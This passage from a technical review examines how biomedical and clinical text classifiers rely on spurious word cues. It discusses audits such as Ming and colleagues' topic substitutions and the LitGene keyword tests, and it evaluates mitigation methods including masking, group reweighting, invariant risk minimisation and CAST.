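The effect varied by label. F1 for randomised trials in humans fell by 0.192 under the most severe change, twice the overall drop, and F1 for case-control studies fell by 0.102. It fell little for cohort studies, cross-sectional studies and meta-analyses. Ming and colleagues suggest that a label is more robust when abstracts name the study design explicitly. That fits the result for meta-analyses but does not explain the large drop for randomised trials, whose abstracts normally say "randomized".

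Drug names may explain the drop for randomised trials. Trial abstracts contain many of them, and a classifier could easily have learned to use them as supporting evidence. When Ming and colleagues hid topic words in half of the training articles, the drop shrank to 0.101, although the test still included the random edits. Topic words therefore probably account for a good part of the original drop.

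Performance also dropped a lot on case reports. Ming and colleagues point out that these articles can often be recognized by their story about one patient, with phrases like "a 45-year-old man". The program was not meant to replace words for people, but it replaced each symptom, organ and drug with an unrelated one, so the story would hardly have made sense.

### A trial that the classifier missed

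In one of Ming and colleagues' examples, the classifier gave too little weight to an informative word. The misclassified article compares two local anaesthetics, ropivacaine and bupivacaine, in two groups of 50 patients having cataract surgery, and its abstract describes a "prospective randomized study". The classifier gave it a 0.452 probability of being a randomised trial, below the threshold of 0.5, so it missed the article, which a search for "randomized" would have found.

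Ming and colleagues made a saliency map of the text. Topic words received much of the total score, and they conclude that these words diluted the influence of "randomized" and "prospective". The way they present articles to the encoder may contribute to this, because the names of the two drugs appear in the keyword list, the chemical list and the title before the abstract begins.

The map alone is weak evidence for dilution, because many topic words together can take a large share of the total even if each has little effect. Deleting the lists of keywords and chemicals and checking whether the probability rises above 0.5 would give stronger evidence. The probability starts at 0.452, so a small change would be enough.

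In a second example, the classifier made the opposite mistake. An article about a finger-prick blood test for kidney transplant patients mentions "outpatient follow-up" as background. The classifier gave the label "follow-up study" a probability of 0.571, although the researchers were only checking the test against ordinary blood samples. Here "follow-up" describes the patients' care, although it looks like a method word. This is closer to a single-word cue than anything in the substitution tests, but the evidence is again a saliency map. Replacing "follow-up" with "care" would show whether that word caused the error.

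More weight on one word would have corrected the first mistake, but correcting the second would have required more attention to the context. A classifier that relied less on individual words might well do worse on the cataract trial. The word "randomized" is also not always enough to determine the label. Another article in the test set has "a randomized controlled trial" in its title, but the subjects were pigs, so it belongs under veterinary trials. The classifier labeled it correctly, with a probability of 0.559. The animal's name is proper evidence for that decision, even though it describes the subjects and not the method.

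### "Mice" and "randomized" in cancer abstracts

An earlier study had already raised the question of when a method word helps. Hisch and Wang (2024), in *Using LLMs to label medical papers according to the CIViC evidence model*, worked with CIViC, an open database in which experts record what the literature says about gene variants in cancer. Each record has an evidence level:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
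|---|---|
| A | An established association in human medicine |
| B | Clinical trials or other data from groups of patients |
| C | Reports on individual patients |
| D | Experiments on animals or cells |
| E | Indirect evidence |

Hisch and Wang fine-tuned six encoders to predict these levels from 3,369 abstracts, some of which had more than one level. The encoders reached F1 scores of 81% to 82.5%, averaged over the levels and weighted by how common each level is. A simple classifier based on short word sequences did almost as well, at 79.8%.

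Hisch and Wang used integrated gradients to find the influential words in 20 test abstracts, four from each level. For level D, "mice" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in five of the six encoders. This is sensible, since the definition of level D includes mouse experiments. All six encoders assigned level D to an abstract about childhood brain tumours that reported longer survival in mice.

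An abstract can also lack the words that would indicate its label. Another abstract describes a drug that brought lasting remission in a type of leukaemia, and the experts assigned it levels C and D. The D comes from a mouse experiment that is in the full paper but not mentioned in the abstract. Hisch and Wang use this example to explain why some abstracts are hard to classify. A classifier could get such a case right only by guessing from something else, such as the drug's name.

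"Mice" may also be a misleading cue. It was the highest-scoring token for BERT on the four abstracts from level E, and Hisch and Wang suspect that the encoders confuse level E with level D when an abstract mentions mice. The evidence for this is weak. Only 36 training abstracts had level E, so the encoders would probably have struggled with that level whatever words the abstracts contained. The high score for "mice" could also mean that the word raised BERT's score for level E, the correct level, rather than level D.

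The same analysis may show a topic cue. For level C, a fragment of "VHL" ranked first or second in five of the six encoders. VHL stands for von Hippel-Lindau disease, a rare inherited condition, and the name doesn't indicate whether a paper reports on a single patient. But Hisch and Wang attribute this result to the particular abstracts in their small sample.

Hisch and Wang have better evidence that such associations exist in the data. A simple classifier that received only structured details from the database, such as the gene variant and treatment, and no abstract, reached an F1 of about 85%. This partial-input baseline shows that the topic alone is a good guide to the evidence level, although the figure may not be directly comparable with the encoders' scores, because each abstract can belong to several database records. Hisch and Wang kept the structured details out of the encoders'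 input, but the abstracts often name the same diseases, genes and drugs, so the encoders could still have learned the association. Finding out whether they did would require a test like Ming and colleagues' substitutions.

In Hisch and Wang's error analysis, "randomized" appears to help. One abstract reports a phase 3 trial of two lung cancer drugs and has levels A and B. BERT assigned only B, while BiomedBERT (formerly PubMedBERT) assigned both and gave "randomized" much more weight. Hisch and Wang think BiomedBERT's vocabulary may have helped, since it has a single token for "randomized", which BERT splits in two. One abstract cannot establish that, and the two encoders also learned from different text. But as with the missed cataract trial, the better prediction came with more weight on a single method word.

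### A drop on papers from 2000

Classifiers of this kind can also do much worse on a new collection of papers without anyone knowing which words, if any, caused the drop. In *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*, Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven biomedical encoders to sort papers into four types. They used 162,380 papers from PLUS, a database McMaster University has maintained since 2003. After trying 1,890 configurations, they tested the best models on held-out PLUS papers and on Clinical Hedges, a McMaster collection of papers from 2000.

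Their three leading models had an average F1 of 0.904 to 0.910 on PLUS and 0.817 to 0.826 on Clinical Hedges. The table gives the results for one of them, a version of BiomedBERT.

| Type of paper | Share of PLUS test papers | F1 | AUROC | Share of Clinical Hedges | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 64.6% | 0.987 | 0.997 | 53.6% | 0.928 | 0.974 |
| Review | 24.6% | 0.961 | 0.996 | 6.4% | 0.677 | 0.953 |
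| Non-experimental | 8.8% | 0.869 | 0.991 | 40.0% | 0.874 | 0.961 |
| Evidence-based guideline | 2.0% | 0.821 | 0.994 | None | – | – |

The averages understate the drop because the PLUS figure includes guidelines, the hardest type, which Clinical Hedges lacks. Over the three types both collections share, this model's average F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.826.

Reviews account for most of the drop, partly because they are rarer in Clinical Hedges than in PLUS. When a type is rarer, the same false positive rate produces more false positives for each correct prediction, which lowers precision. If the model had made errors at the same rates on both datasets, the smaller share of reviews would have reduced their F1 to about 0.90. The actual F1 was 0.677, and AUROC, which does not depend on how common a type is, also fell, so the model was also worse at recognising reviews in Clinical Hedges.

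Single words are one plausible explanation. Authors in 2000 may have written "systematic review" less often in their abstracts, so a classifier that depended on the phrase would have missed older reviews. Zhou and colleagues offer three other explanations: changes in the classification criteria, in the literature since 2000, and in how papers report their results. Only the last two could easily involve words, and even those need not involve a spurious cue.

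How each collection selected its papers may also matter. PLUS finds papers with a search filter for research methods, so its letters and commentaries probably contain method words. Letters and commentaries are only some of the non-experimental papers, which are rare in PLUS but make up 40% of Clinical Hedges. A classifier trained on PLUS would have seen few ordinary letters, and many of the errors on Clinical Hedges confused non-experimental papers with the other two types.

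Zhou and colleagues leave the analysis of individual words to future work. Their result is good evidence of a distribution shift, but it does not identify words as the cause. One could test this by adding or removing a phrase such as "systematic review" in the misclassified reviews from 2000 and counting how many predictions change.

### Twelve keywords in gene summaries

The most direct evidence against reliance on single words comes from a test on descriptions of genes. Macaulay, Jararweh and colleagues (2026) built LitGene by further training PubMedBERT on text summaries of what genes do. This training brought each gene's vector closer to the vectors for related terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions. They then fine-tuned LitGene to predict properties of genes and the proteins they encode.

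One of these tasks is to decide whether a protein is soluble. In a SHAP analysis, "transmembrane" received the highest score for the insoluble class. Proteins that span a cell membrane have water-repelling parts, so the word is good evidence of insolubility. It is even close to the label itself, because some of the labels were based on where in the cell the protein is found. The keyword is legitimate, but LitGene might apply it without regard to context.

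Macaulay and colleagues tested whether LitGene relies on keywords to identify soluble proteins. They first selected 151 genes that encode soluble proteins but have "membrane" in their summaries. A classifier that followed the keyword would get all of them wrong, but LitGene got 76% right. They then masked "transmembrane" in every summary, and accuracy on the affected genes changed by only about 1.5 percentage points.

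These results show that LitGene does not simply label a protein insoluble whenever it finds the word "membrane", but the word could still have a smaller influence. The error rate was 24% in the subset, compared with about 15% for the whole benchmark. The word may have caused some of the additional errors, but soluble proteins with "membrane" in their summaries may also be harder to classify regardless, since a protein that attaches to a membrane without crossing it is a borderline case.

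The masking test can leave other cues in place, just as deleting "smokes" from a note can leave a mention of tobacco. The summary of a transmembrane protein may also call it a receptor, a channel or a transporter, and these words suggest the same answer. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so LitGene could have become much less confident without any change in accuracy. New errors could also have been offset by predictions that masking corrected.

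A classifier based only on the word "membrane" had an accuracy of 0.75, which is most of the way from guessing (about 0.51) to LitGene's 0.85. LitGene clearly uses more than that one word. Macaulay and colleagues also report that LitGene beat two classifiers based on word counts, but those reached an F1 of only 0.67. Since a single keyword was right 75% of the time, the word-count classifiers were probably poorly fitted and are weak baselines.

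The wider audit covered 12 keywords in four tasks: solubility, location in the cell, sensitivity to the number of gene copies, and which of two patterns of chemical marks appears on the proteins that package DNA. To choose the keywords, Macaulay and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each task and took the words with the largest weights. They then tested LitGene on the opposite-class subset for each keyword. Accuracy never fell below 0.60, whereas a classifier that relied only on the keyword would have scored zero.

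This is strong evidence that none of the 12 words decides LitGene's predictions by itself. The evidence covers four tasks, so it is broader than most tests of this kind, and the keywords were the words most likely to have such an effect. But scoring above zero is easy. In a task with two equally common labels, random guessing would get half of such a subset right. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of soluble proteins without a certain keyword and 60% of those with it. The 60% would match the lowest score in the audit, even though the classifier's error rate is four times as high when the keyword is present.

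LitGene's F1 on the four tasks ranged from 0.83 to 0.87, so an accuracy of 0.60 suggests a substantial drop for at least one keyword. The larger drops involved words that predict the label well, such as "transcriptional" and "activator". Macaulay and colleagues explain that genes with such a word but the opposite label are ambiguous. That is reasonable, but a classifier would also be most likely to rely too much on words that are strong predictors. Removing "activator" from the misclassified summaries would help distinguish the two explanations. Some subsets must also have been small, because the chemical marks task has only 184 labelled genes.

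The audit reveals little about whether LitGene relies on only a few words. LitGene may correctly call a protein soluble, despite the word "membrane", because the summary also contains "cytosolic". In that case a single word still decides the label, though a better one. The audit also cannot find words that LitGene learned to use but the simple classifier did not. On the chemical-marks task, a word-count classifier reached an F1 of 0.87, about the same as LitGene's 0.86, so individual words may be nearly all that a model needs.

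Before fine-tuning for any of these tasks, LitGene can match genes to Gene Ontology terms by comparing their vectors. To test whether this depends on longer phrases, Macaulay and colleagues masked every multi-word term name in the gene summaries, which affected 84.5% of the summaries and about a tenth of their text. The share of terms that were closer to related genes than to unrelated ones fell only from 99.15% to 99.04%. LitGene can evidently make these matches without the exact names. But single words such as "membrane" remained, and LitGene averages the vectors of all the tokens in a summary, which may limit the effect of removing a few.

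LitGene did learn shortcuts from an earlier version of the summaries. Some of these summaries contained PubMed reference numbers, authors' names and other identifiers that were the same for genes with similar functions, probably because one paper had described several related genes. Macaulay and colleagues report that the model used these identifiers to make predictions. They found the problem by reading summaries, and removed the identifiers before the tests described above. They also removed genes with fewer than ten words of description and those with identical summaries. LitGene's good results in the audit may therefore depend partly on this cleaning.

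## Training classifiers to rely less on spurious words

Macaulay and colleagues could delete the reference numbers from their gene summaries because they had noticed them. Developers often don't know in advance which words a classifier will rely on, so it matters how much each training remedy requires them to know. Some remedies require the exact word, others require only a type of word or the source of each text, and one uses a language model to search for the words.

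### Deleting or swapping known words

In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted gendered words from clinical notes and tested what a classifier could still learn. They first deleted 20 hand-picked words, such as pronouns, from about 1,300 notes and trained BERT to predict the patient's gender. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

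After one pass through the training notes, the deletion had lowered the coefficient from 0.94 to −0.06, but after ten passes it was back up to 0.88. ClinicalBERT's coefficient rose less, from 0.00 to 0.56. The models evidently took longer to learn the remaining clues to gender, so anyone who checked after one pass would have thought the deletion had worked.

To find more of these clues, Minot and colleagues ranked the words in MIMIC-III by how often they occurred in women's notes and in men's notes. A word with ranks r₁ and r₂ contributes to the difference between the two sets in proportion to

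|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1)), with α = ⅓

The formula gives more weight to common words. A word that ranks 10th in one set and 1,000th in the other scores about three times as high as a word that ranks 1,000th in one and 100,000th in the other. High-scoring words included "she", "husband" and "hysterectomy". Deleting the top 268 words, which made up 10% of the total difference, lowered the coefficient for gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2.

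Diagnosis prediction declined much less. For six of ten common diagnoses, performance did not drop noticeably until the deleted words made up about 80% of the difference. Urinary tract infection was the exception. The classifier could no longer predict it at all, but the coefficient for that diagnosis was only 0.23 before any deletion. These results show how much the deletions reduced performance, but not whether the diagnosis classifiers had relied on gender beforehand.

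A word like "hysterectomy" reveals the patient's sex but is also part of the medical history, so deleting it can remove real evidence. *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* reports that a method for removing gender information from word vectors did worse than an ordinary medical BERT on two clinical prediction tasks. The paper's explanation, that a patient's sex carries clinical information, is plausible, but the method may also have damaged other information in the vectors.

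Counterfactual augmentation keeps the word but removes its correlation with the label. The developer adds an edited copy of each training note, changing the cue but not the label. At the first invented hospital, each of the 380 notes with "smokes" would get a copy that says the patient has never smoked, and each of the other 620 a copy that says the patient smokes. "Smokes" would then occur in half of the drug users' notes and half of the others, so it would no longer help predict the label.

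This works only if the developer can name the cue and edit everything that goes with it, including "tobacco" and "two packs a day". The edits can also create new cues. In the sentence pair about Nepalese temples, GPT-4o replaced "no one knows" with "unknown". If it did that in many contradictory pairs, "unknown" could become a sign of contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the hundreds of edited texts from their tests out of training so that they could use them for evaluation. They also cite earlier evidence that the benefit of training on edited texts depends on the kind of edit, and that augmented data can introduce new artifacts.

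### Masking topic words

Ming and colleagues assumed that no drug or disease name should affect how their classifier assigns publication types, so they didn't need to know which names were acting as spurious cues. In half of the training articles, a program replaced each topic term it found with a marker for its category. "Bupivacaine", for example, became a marker meaning "chemical". The other half kept their original wording, so the encoder still learned from real names.

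They also tried to remove the topic from the encoder's internal vector, using a method called domain-adversarial training. The encoder passes the vector for each article to two classifiers. One predicts the 61 publication types, and the other predicts which of 53 topics the article covers, such as "Animals" or "Cardiovascular Diseases". The topic classifier learns in the usual way. But when its error signal travels back into the encoder, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign. The encoder's weights θ therefore change according to

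θ ← θ − η · (∂L_types/∂θ − λ · ∂L_topics/∂θ)

Here η is the size of the step, and the two L terms are the errors of the two classifiers. The first term makes the publication type easier to predict, and the second makes the topic harder to predict. If p is the share of the maximum training time that has passed, then

λ = 0.5 · (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

This is 0 at the start of training, 0.23 a tenth of the way through and 0.49 halfway through, so the encoder can learn something about the task before the pressure to hide the topic builds up.

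The table compares results on the original test articles with results on the most severely altered ones, in which the program replaced every topic term and also made random edits.

| Training | Micro-F1, original articles | Micro-F1, altered articles | Correct predictions lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% | 11.25 hours |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.55% | 11.25 hours |
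| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.31% | 19.8 hours |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% | 19.8 hours |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding adversarial training saved another 0.6 percentage points of correct predictions and made training take three-quarters longer. Even with both methods, the classifier lost a fifth of its correct predictions, though the random edits must have caused some of that loss.

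The masked classifier also assigned more labels. On the original articles, its recall was 0.680, up from 0.658, and its precision was 0.656, down from 0.677. A classifier that assigns more labels will keep more of its correct ones however the articles are altered. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold, also rose on the altered articles, from 0.637 to 0.659, so assigning more labels doesn't fully explain the gain.

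A bigger reservation is that the test favours the training method, because Ming and colleagues used the same program and the same six categories to choose which words to mask in training and which to replace in testing. The classifier learned to do without the terms this program recognises, but it might still depend on a topic that an abstract expresses in other ways.

Masking every training article was worse than masking half. Micro-F1 fell to 0.661 on the original articles and 0.591 on the altered ones. Masking every article removes all real drug names from the training data, though the classifier must handle them in use, and it probably also removes some useful evidence.

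Ming and colleagues report that all three treated models beat the ordinary one on the original articles, with p-values below 0.001, but the results are better described as no clear loss than as an improvement. They used a t-test across 1,000 random resamples of the test set, which can make a trivial difference look significant because drawing more resamples shrinks the p-value without adding data. The confidence intervals overlap, and on the 22 publication types that matter most for systematic reviews, the masked model's average F1 was slightly lower than the ordinary model's (0.685 against 0.689).

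Adversarial training may have done so little by itself because the 53 topics were too broad. A vector could contain no information about whether an article concerns heart disease and still change when one anaesthetic replaces another. Alternatively, the encoder may have kept topic information in a form that its own topic classifier could not detect but a new classifier could.

The combined method corrected the cataract trial that the ordinary classifier had missed, raising the probability of "randomised trial" from 0.452 to 0.696. It also narrowly corrected the false "follow-up study" label on the kidney transplant article, with a probability of 0.482. It was more likely to fix an error if the text explicitly named the study design.

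But it also introduced an error on the randomised trial in pigs, where it lowered the probability of the correct label, veterinary trial, from 0.559 to 0.495, so the classifier no longer assigned it. "Animals" was one of the 53 topics that the encoder had learned to hide, and a veterinary trial is hard to recognise without knowing that the subjects were animals. Ming and colleagues had excluded topics from the same branches of the subject index as the publication types, but they missed this one because it is irrelevant to most labels, though essential to a few. Both methods require a developer to decide beforehand what the classifier should ignore, and here one decision had to cover 61 labels.

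### Balancing groups of examples

A developer who can tell which training texts contain the cue can balance the data without altering any text. The invented hospital's notes fall into four groups: 240 for drug users with the word "smokes", 60 for drug users without it, 140 for other patients with it and 560 for other patients without it. Picking 60 notes at random from each group gives a sample in which "smokes" is uncorrelated with drug use. This discards 760 notes and raises the share of drug users from 30% to 50%. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the notes and give those from small groups more weight.

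In last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, the developer first fine-tunes the whole network on all the data, then freezes everything except the output layer and retrains that layer on the balanced sample. A small sample may be enough because the output layer has few weights. The method assumes that the network has already learned to recognize the real evidence but gives it too little weight.

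A product of experts takes a different route. The developer trains a small model that receives only the suspected cues, and multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_bias(y | cues)

Training reduces the error of this product, but afterwards the developer uses only the main model. Suppose the small model gives notes with "smokes" a 63% chance of drug use, and the main model gives them 50%. The product is 63%, which already includes everything the word can contribute, so learning the word in the main model as well would not reduce the error. The largest remaining errors come from notes where the cue misleads, so these notes have the most influence on what the main model learns.

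Ravuru and Srivastava compared several such methods. They defined the groups using the patterns that UNMASK had found, so they did not have to label groups by hand. The table gives averages over three training runs. HANS contains the sentence pairs that break the word-overlap rule and pairs that follow it, and CivilComments is the set of toxic and harmless online comments.

| Training | HANS accuracy, BERT | HANS accuracy, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
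|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |

The ranking reverses between the two tasks. On HANS, a product of experts with group weights raised BERT's score by 12.6 percentage points, while lowering it by no more than 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI pairs. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining did best. It slightly exceeded the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with hand-labelled groups, but BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

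Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the difference depends on where the shortcut is. They think the frozen network already separates toxic from harmless comments well, and the output layer only has to stop counting mentions of a religion or sexual orientation as evidence of toxicity. In sentence pairs, the shortcuts are spread over three labels and many patterns, and reweighting the final features can't undo them. For BERT, reweighting lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by 3.4 points and worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by negation, from 62% to 38%.

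Longer training might have achieved much of the gain on HANS without any special method. Ravuru and Srivastava trained their ordinary BERT for at most five passes through the data, and it reached 52.4%. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from a BERT of the same size with ordinary training, and found that accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass.

The treated BERT also still followed the overlap rule much of the time. On pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, its accuracy rose from 10% to 55% when the second sentence only reused words from the first. The 55% varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over the three runs. When the second sentence of such a pair repeated an unbroken stretch of the first, accuracy rose from 1% to only 19%.

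On CivilComments, the choice of cues mattered as much as the method. As an alternative to UNMASK that needs less computation, Ravuru and Srivastava used the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, all of them insults. With last-layer retraining, groups based on these words gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 71.8% for the UNMASK patterns, six of which included names of religious, ethnic or other groups. With a product of experts, the insults gave 69.3% and the UNMASK patterns 66.0%.

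That second result was a trade-off between two kinds of error. For all eight identities in the dataset, the product of experts with UNMASK's patterns was better than the simpler alternatives at recognising harmless comments that mention the group, but worse at recognising toxic ones. Averaged over all 16 combinations of identity and label, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. A moderator would still notice the difference, because the product of experts lets more abuse through and the simpler alternatives delete more harmless comments.

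These methods can also lower accuracy when applied to words that are not spurious. When Ravuru and Srivastava balanced film reviews on sentiment words such as "superb", last-layer retraining barely changed BERT's accuracy on those reviews (92.1% before, 91.9% after), but accuracy on tweets fell from 79.0% to 75.3%. A cruder method, which erases the directions associated with the words from the network's vectors, lowered accuracy on the reviews to 72.2%. These results come from single training runs.

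One method in the comparison requires no knowledge of the cue. It trains a model once, finds the training examples the model got wrong, and trains again with more weight on those, since a model that relies on a shortcut should fail mostly on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on CivilComments because BERT's error rate there was only about 3%, which left too few mistakes to learn from.

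### Learning what holds in every source

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, needs a record of where each training text came from, but no list of suspicious words. It exploits the fact that a spurious cue may be more reliable in one source than in another. If Φ is the classifier and Rᵉ its average error on texts from source e, the version that Grunenwald and colleagues used minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

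The first term is the ordinary error. In the second, w is a hypothetical multiplier on all the classifier's scores, and λ is now the weight of the penalty. If raising or lowering w would reduce the error in some source, the derivative is not zero and the classifier is penalized.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and a token matches the label in 70% of texts from one source and 90% of texts from another. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on equal amounts of text from both sources learns the average, 80%, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The ideal score is 0.85 in the first source and 2.20 in the second, so the classifier is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. IRM penalizes both errors. The classifier can avoid the penalty by ignoring the token and using evidence that is equally reliable in every source. IRM would not penalize the use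 of a spurious token that was equally reliable in both sources.

Grunenwald and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters how the shortcut arises, so they built three kinds:

- The label produces the cue. They inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text, chosen to match the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- A hidden variable influences both the label and the cue. The cue reflected the hidden variable almost perfectly in one source and with 10% errors in the other.
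- Selection creates the link. They kept mostly texts in which some existing feature agreed with the label. For film plots, this feature was the length of the description.

In the test texts, the link between cue and label was reversed. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training and with IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews (helpful or not) | News (four topics) | Film plots (thriller or romance) |
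|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the cue | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Hidden variable | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

IRM did better in all nine cases but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts like those in training. A small difference between the sources was often enough for the penalty to start working, and a larger one generally helped more. However, the test favors IRM because completely reversing the cue does the most possible damage to any classifier that uses it. Real sources rarely differ in a way that suits IRM so well.

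The next experiment used a naturally occurring link between gender and profession in a collection of online biographies, where some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and sampled two training sources, in which 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training texts to make the real evidence less predictive. When they reversed the gender pattern for testing, accuracy over ten such pairs averaged 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM.

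Ordinary training did worst on professions with similar biographies, where gender is the easiest way to tell them apart. Its accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was 8%, which IRM raised to 47%.

Actors' names caused more difficulty. Following Eshuijs and colleagues, the researchers added names to 5% of the film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman's in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment every time in one source and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows the results with λ = 100, the same strong penalty as in the earlier experiments.

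| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name that matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name that contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

With a stronger IRM penalty, the classifier became much steadier but lost over 4 points on unaltered reviews. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, did not reduce overall test accuracy, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 without IRM.

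Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the cue's meaning. Unlike "moon" in a book review, an actor's name has associations from pretraining, some of which may bear on whether people liked the film. Suppressing the name can then also suppress useful information that overlaps with it. This explanation seems likely, but the actor experiment also differed from the others in how often the cue appeared and how reliable it was. Planting meaningless names at the same rate would have been a useful comparison. Clinical words would nearly always have meaningful associations; "smokes", for example, is related to much else in a patient's history.

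There are other reasons to be cautious about applying IRM to hospital data. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the network and trained only the output layer, and they warn that a large network may satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut if all its weights are trained. They also cite earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on natural sources, such as different genres of writing.

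The sources in these experiments also all had the same mix of labels. Hospitals that pool their notes often differ in how common an illness is. Because the illness affects what a patient says and what a doctor writes, the best prediction for a given note changes with how common the illness is. IRM then searches for a single rule that is right at every hospital when none exists. Backdoor adjustment also needs a record of each note's hospital, but it is designed to correct for such differences.

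### Subtracting features for formatting

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) introduces concept-guided artifact suppression tuning (CAST), a method designed for clinical notes. It needs less advance knowledge than the other methods, except retraining on mistakes. CAST targets features of a note's form, such as line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace names in MIMIC notes. These can predict an outcome because sicker patients have longer or differently structured notes, or because one ward uses its own template.

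CAST starts with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used to split a model's internal vectors into features. Mu and Chen trained theirs on 200,000 MIMIC notes, with 8,192 possible features and 64 active per token in the main version. For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe what the passages had in common. Gemini also classified each feature by whether it was an artifact and whether it was related to mortality.

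Because such judgements vary, they ran the labelling three times. A feature counted as an artifact only if it was labelled as formatting or removed personal details in all three runs, and never as related to mortality. About half of the features labelled as artifacts in at least one run qualified. This rule reduces the risk of suppressing medical evidence, but three runs of one language model can make the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels.

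During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts the artifact features from the vector hₜ of each token at one layer:

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ dⱼ

Here zₜⱼ is how active feature j is at token t, dⱼ is what that feature adds to the vector, and the sum covers only the artifact features. The rest of the vector passes through unchanged, including anything the autoencoder failed to capture. The layers above then learn to predict without the subtracted features.

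Mu and Chen tested CAST by predicting from MIMIC-IV discharge notes whether patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They used ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts longer texts, and applied the subtraction at layer 8 or 11. For comparison, they deleted the visible artifacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROCs, including those for CAST with two types of autoencoder.

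| Encoder and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, standard autoencoder | CAST, nested autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST significantly improved the AUROC in four of the eight comparisons against ordinary fine-tuning, three of them with ClinicalBERT. It made no clear difference with Longformer at layer 8 and did worse with the nested autoencoder at layer 11. Deaths account for only about 3.6% of the test notes, so the area under the precision-recall curve is arguably the more relevant measure, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant gain on it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the significance tests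 do not account for variation between runs.

Simple deletion did about as well as CAST at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, where their AUROCs differed by 0.003 and their areas under the precision-recall curve by 0.001. In the other three settings, deletion had a lower AUROC than CAST with the standard autoencoder and did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A hospital could still try deletion first, since it doesn't require an autoencoder or labelling thousands of features.

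At the usual threshold of 0.5, CAST raised F1 in all eight comparisons, in one case from 0.20 to 0.32. But when Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model on separate validation notes, no gain was significant. The advantage at 0.5 comes largely from how the models scale their probabilities.

CAST made the predicted probabilities of death more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, but they were still poor. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.05 to 0.16 for CAST. Giving every patient a 3.6% chance of dying, regardless of their notes, would score 0.035, better than any of the models. All the models greatly overstated the risk, probably because training gave each death about 26 times as much weight as each survival.

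A comparison using ClinicalBERT at layer 11 gives better evidence that the choice of features matters. Subtracting artifact features improved the model's predictions, whereas subtracting the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, so the gain does not come merely from removing part of the vector. Subtracting randomly selected features would have been a stricter control, because removing the most relevant ones is bound to make predictions worse.

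Mu and Chen also estimated how much each remaining feature raised or lowered ClinicalBERT's predictions. Some results make medical sense. Features for walking independently lowered the predicted risk, and one for palliative care raised it. But a feature for a "soft" abdomen, normally a reassuring finding, was among those that raised the risk most, and a feature for mentions of a patient's improvement also raised it. CAST leaves such features alone because they have medical content, so it would not correct the model's predictions at a hospital that refers patients to palliative care much earlier than the hospital that supplied the training data.

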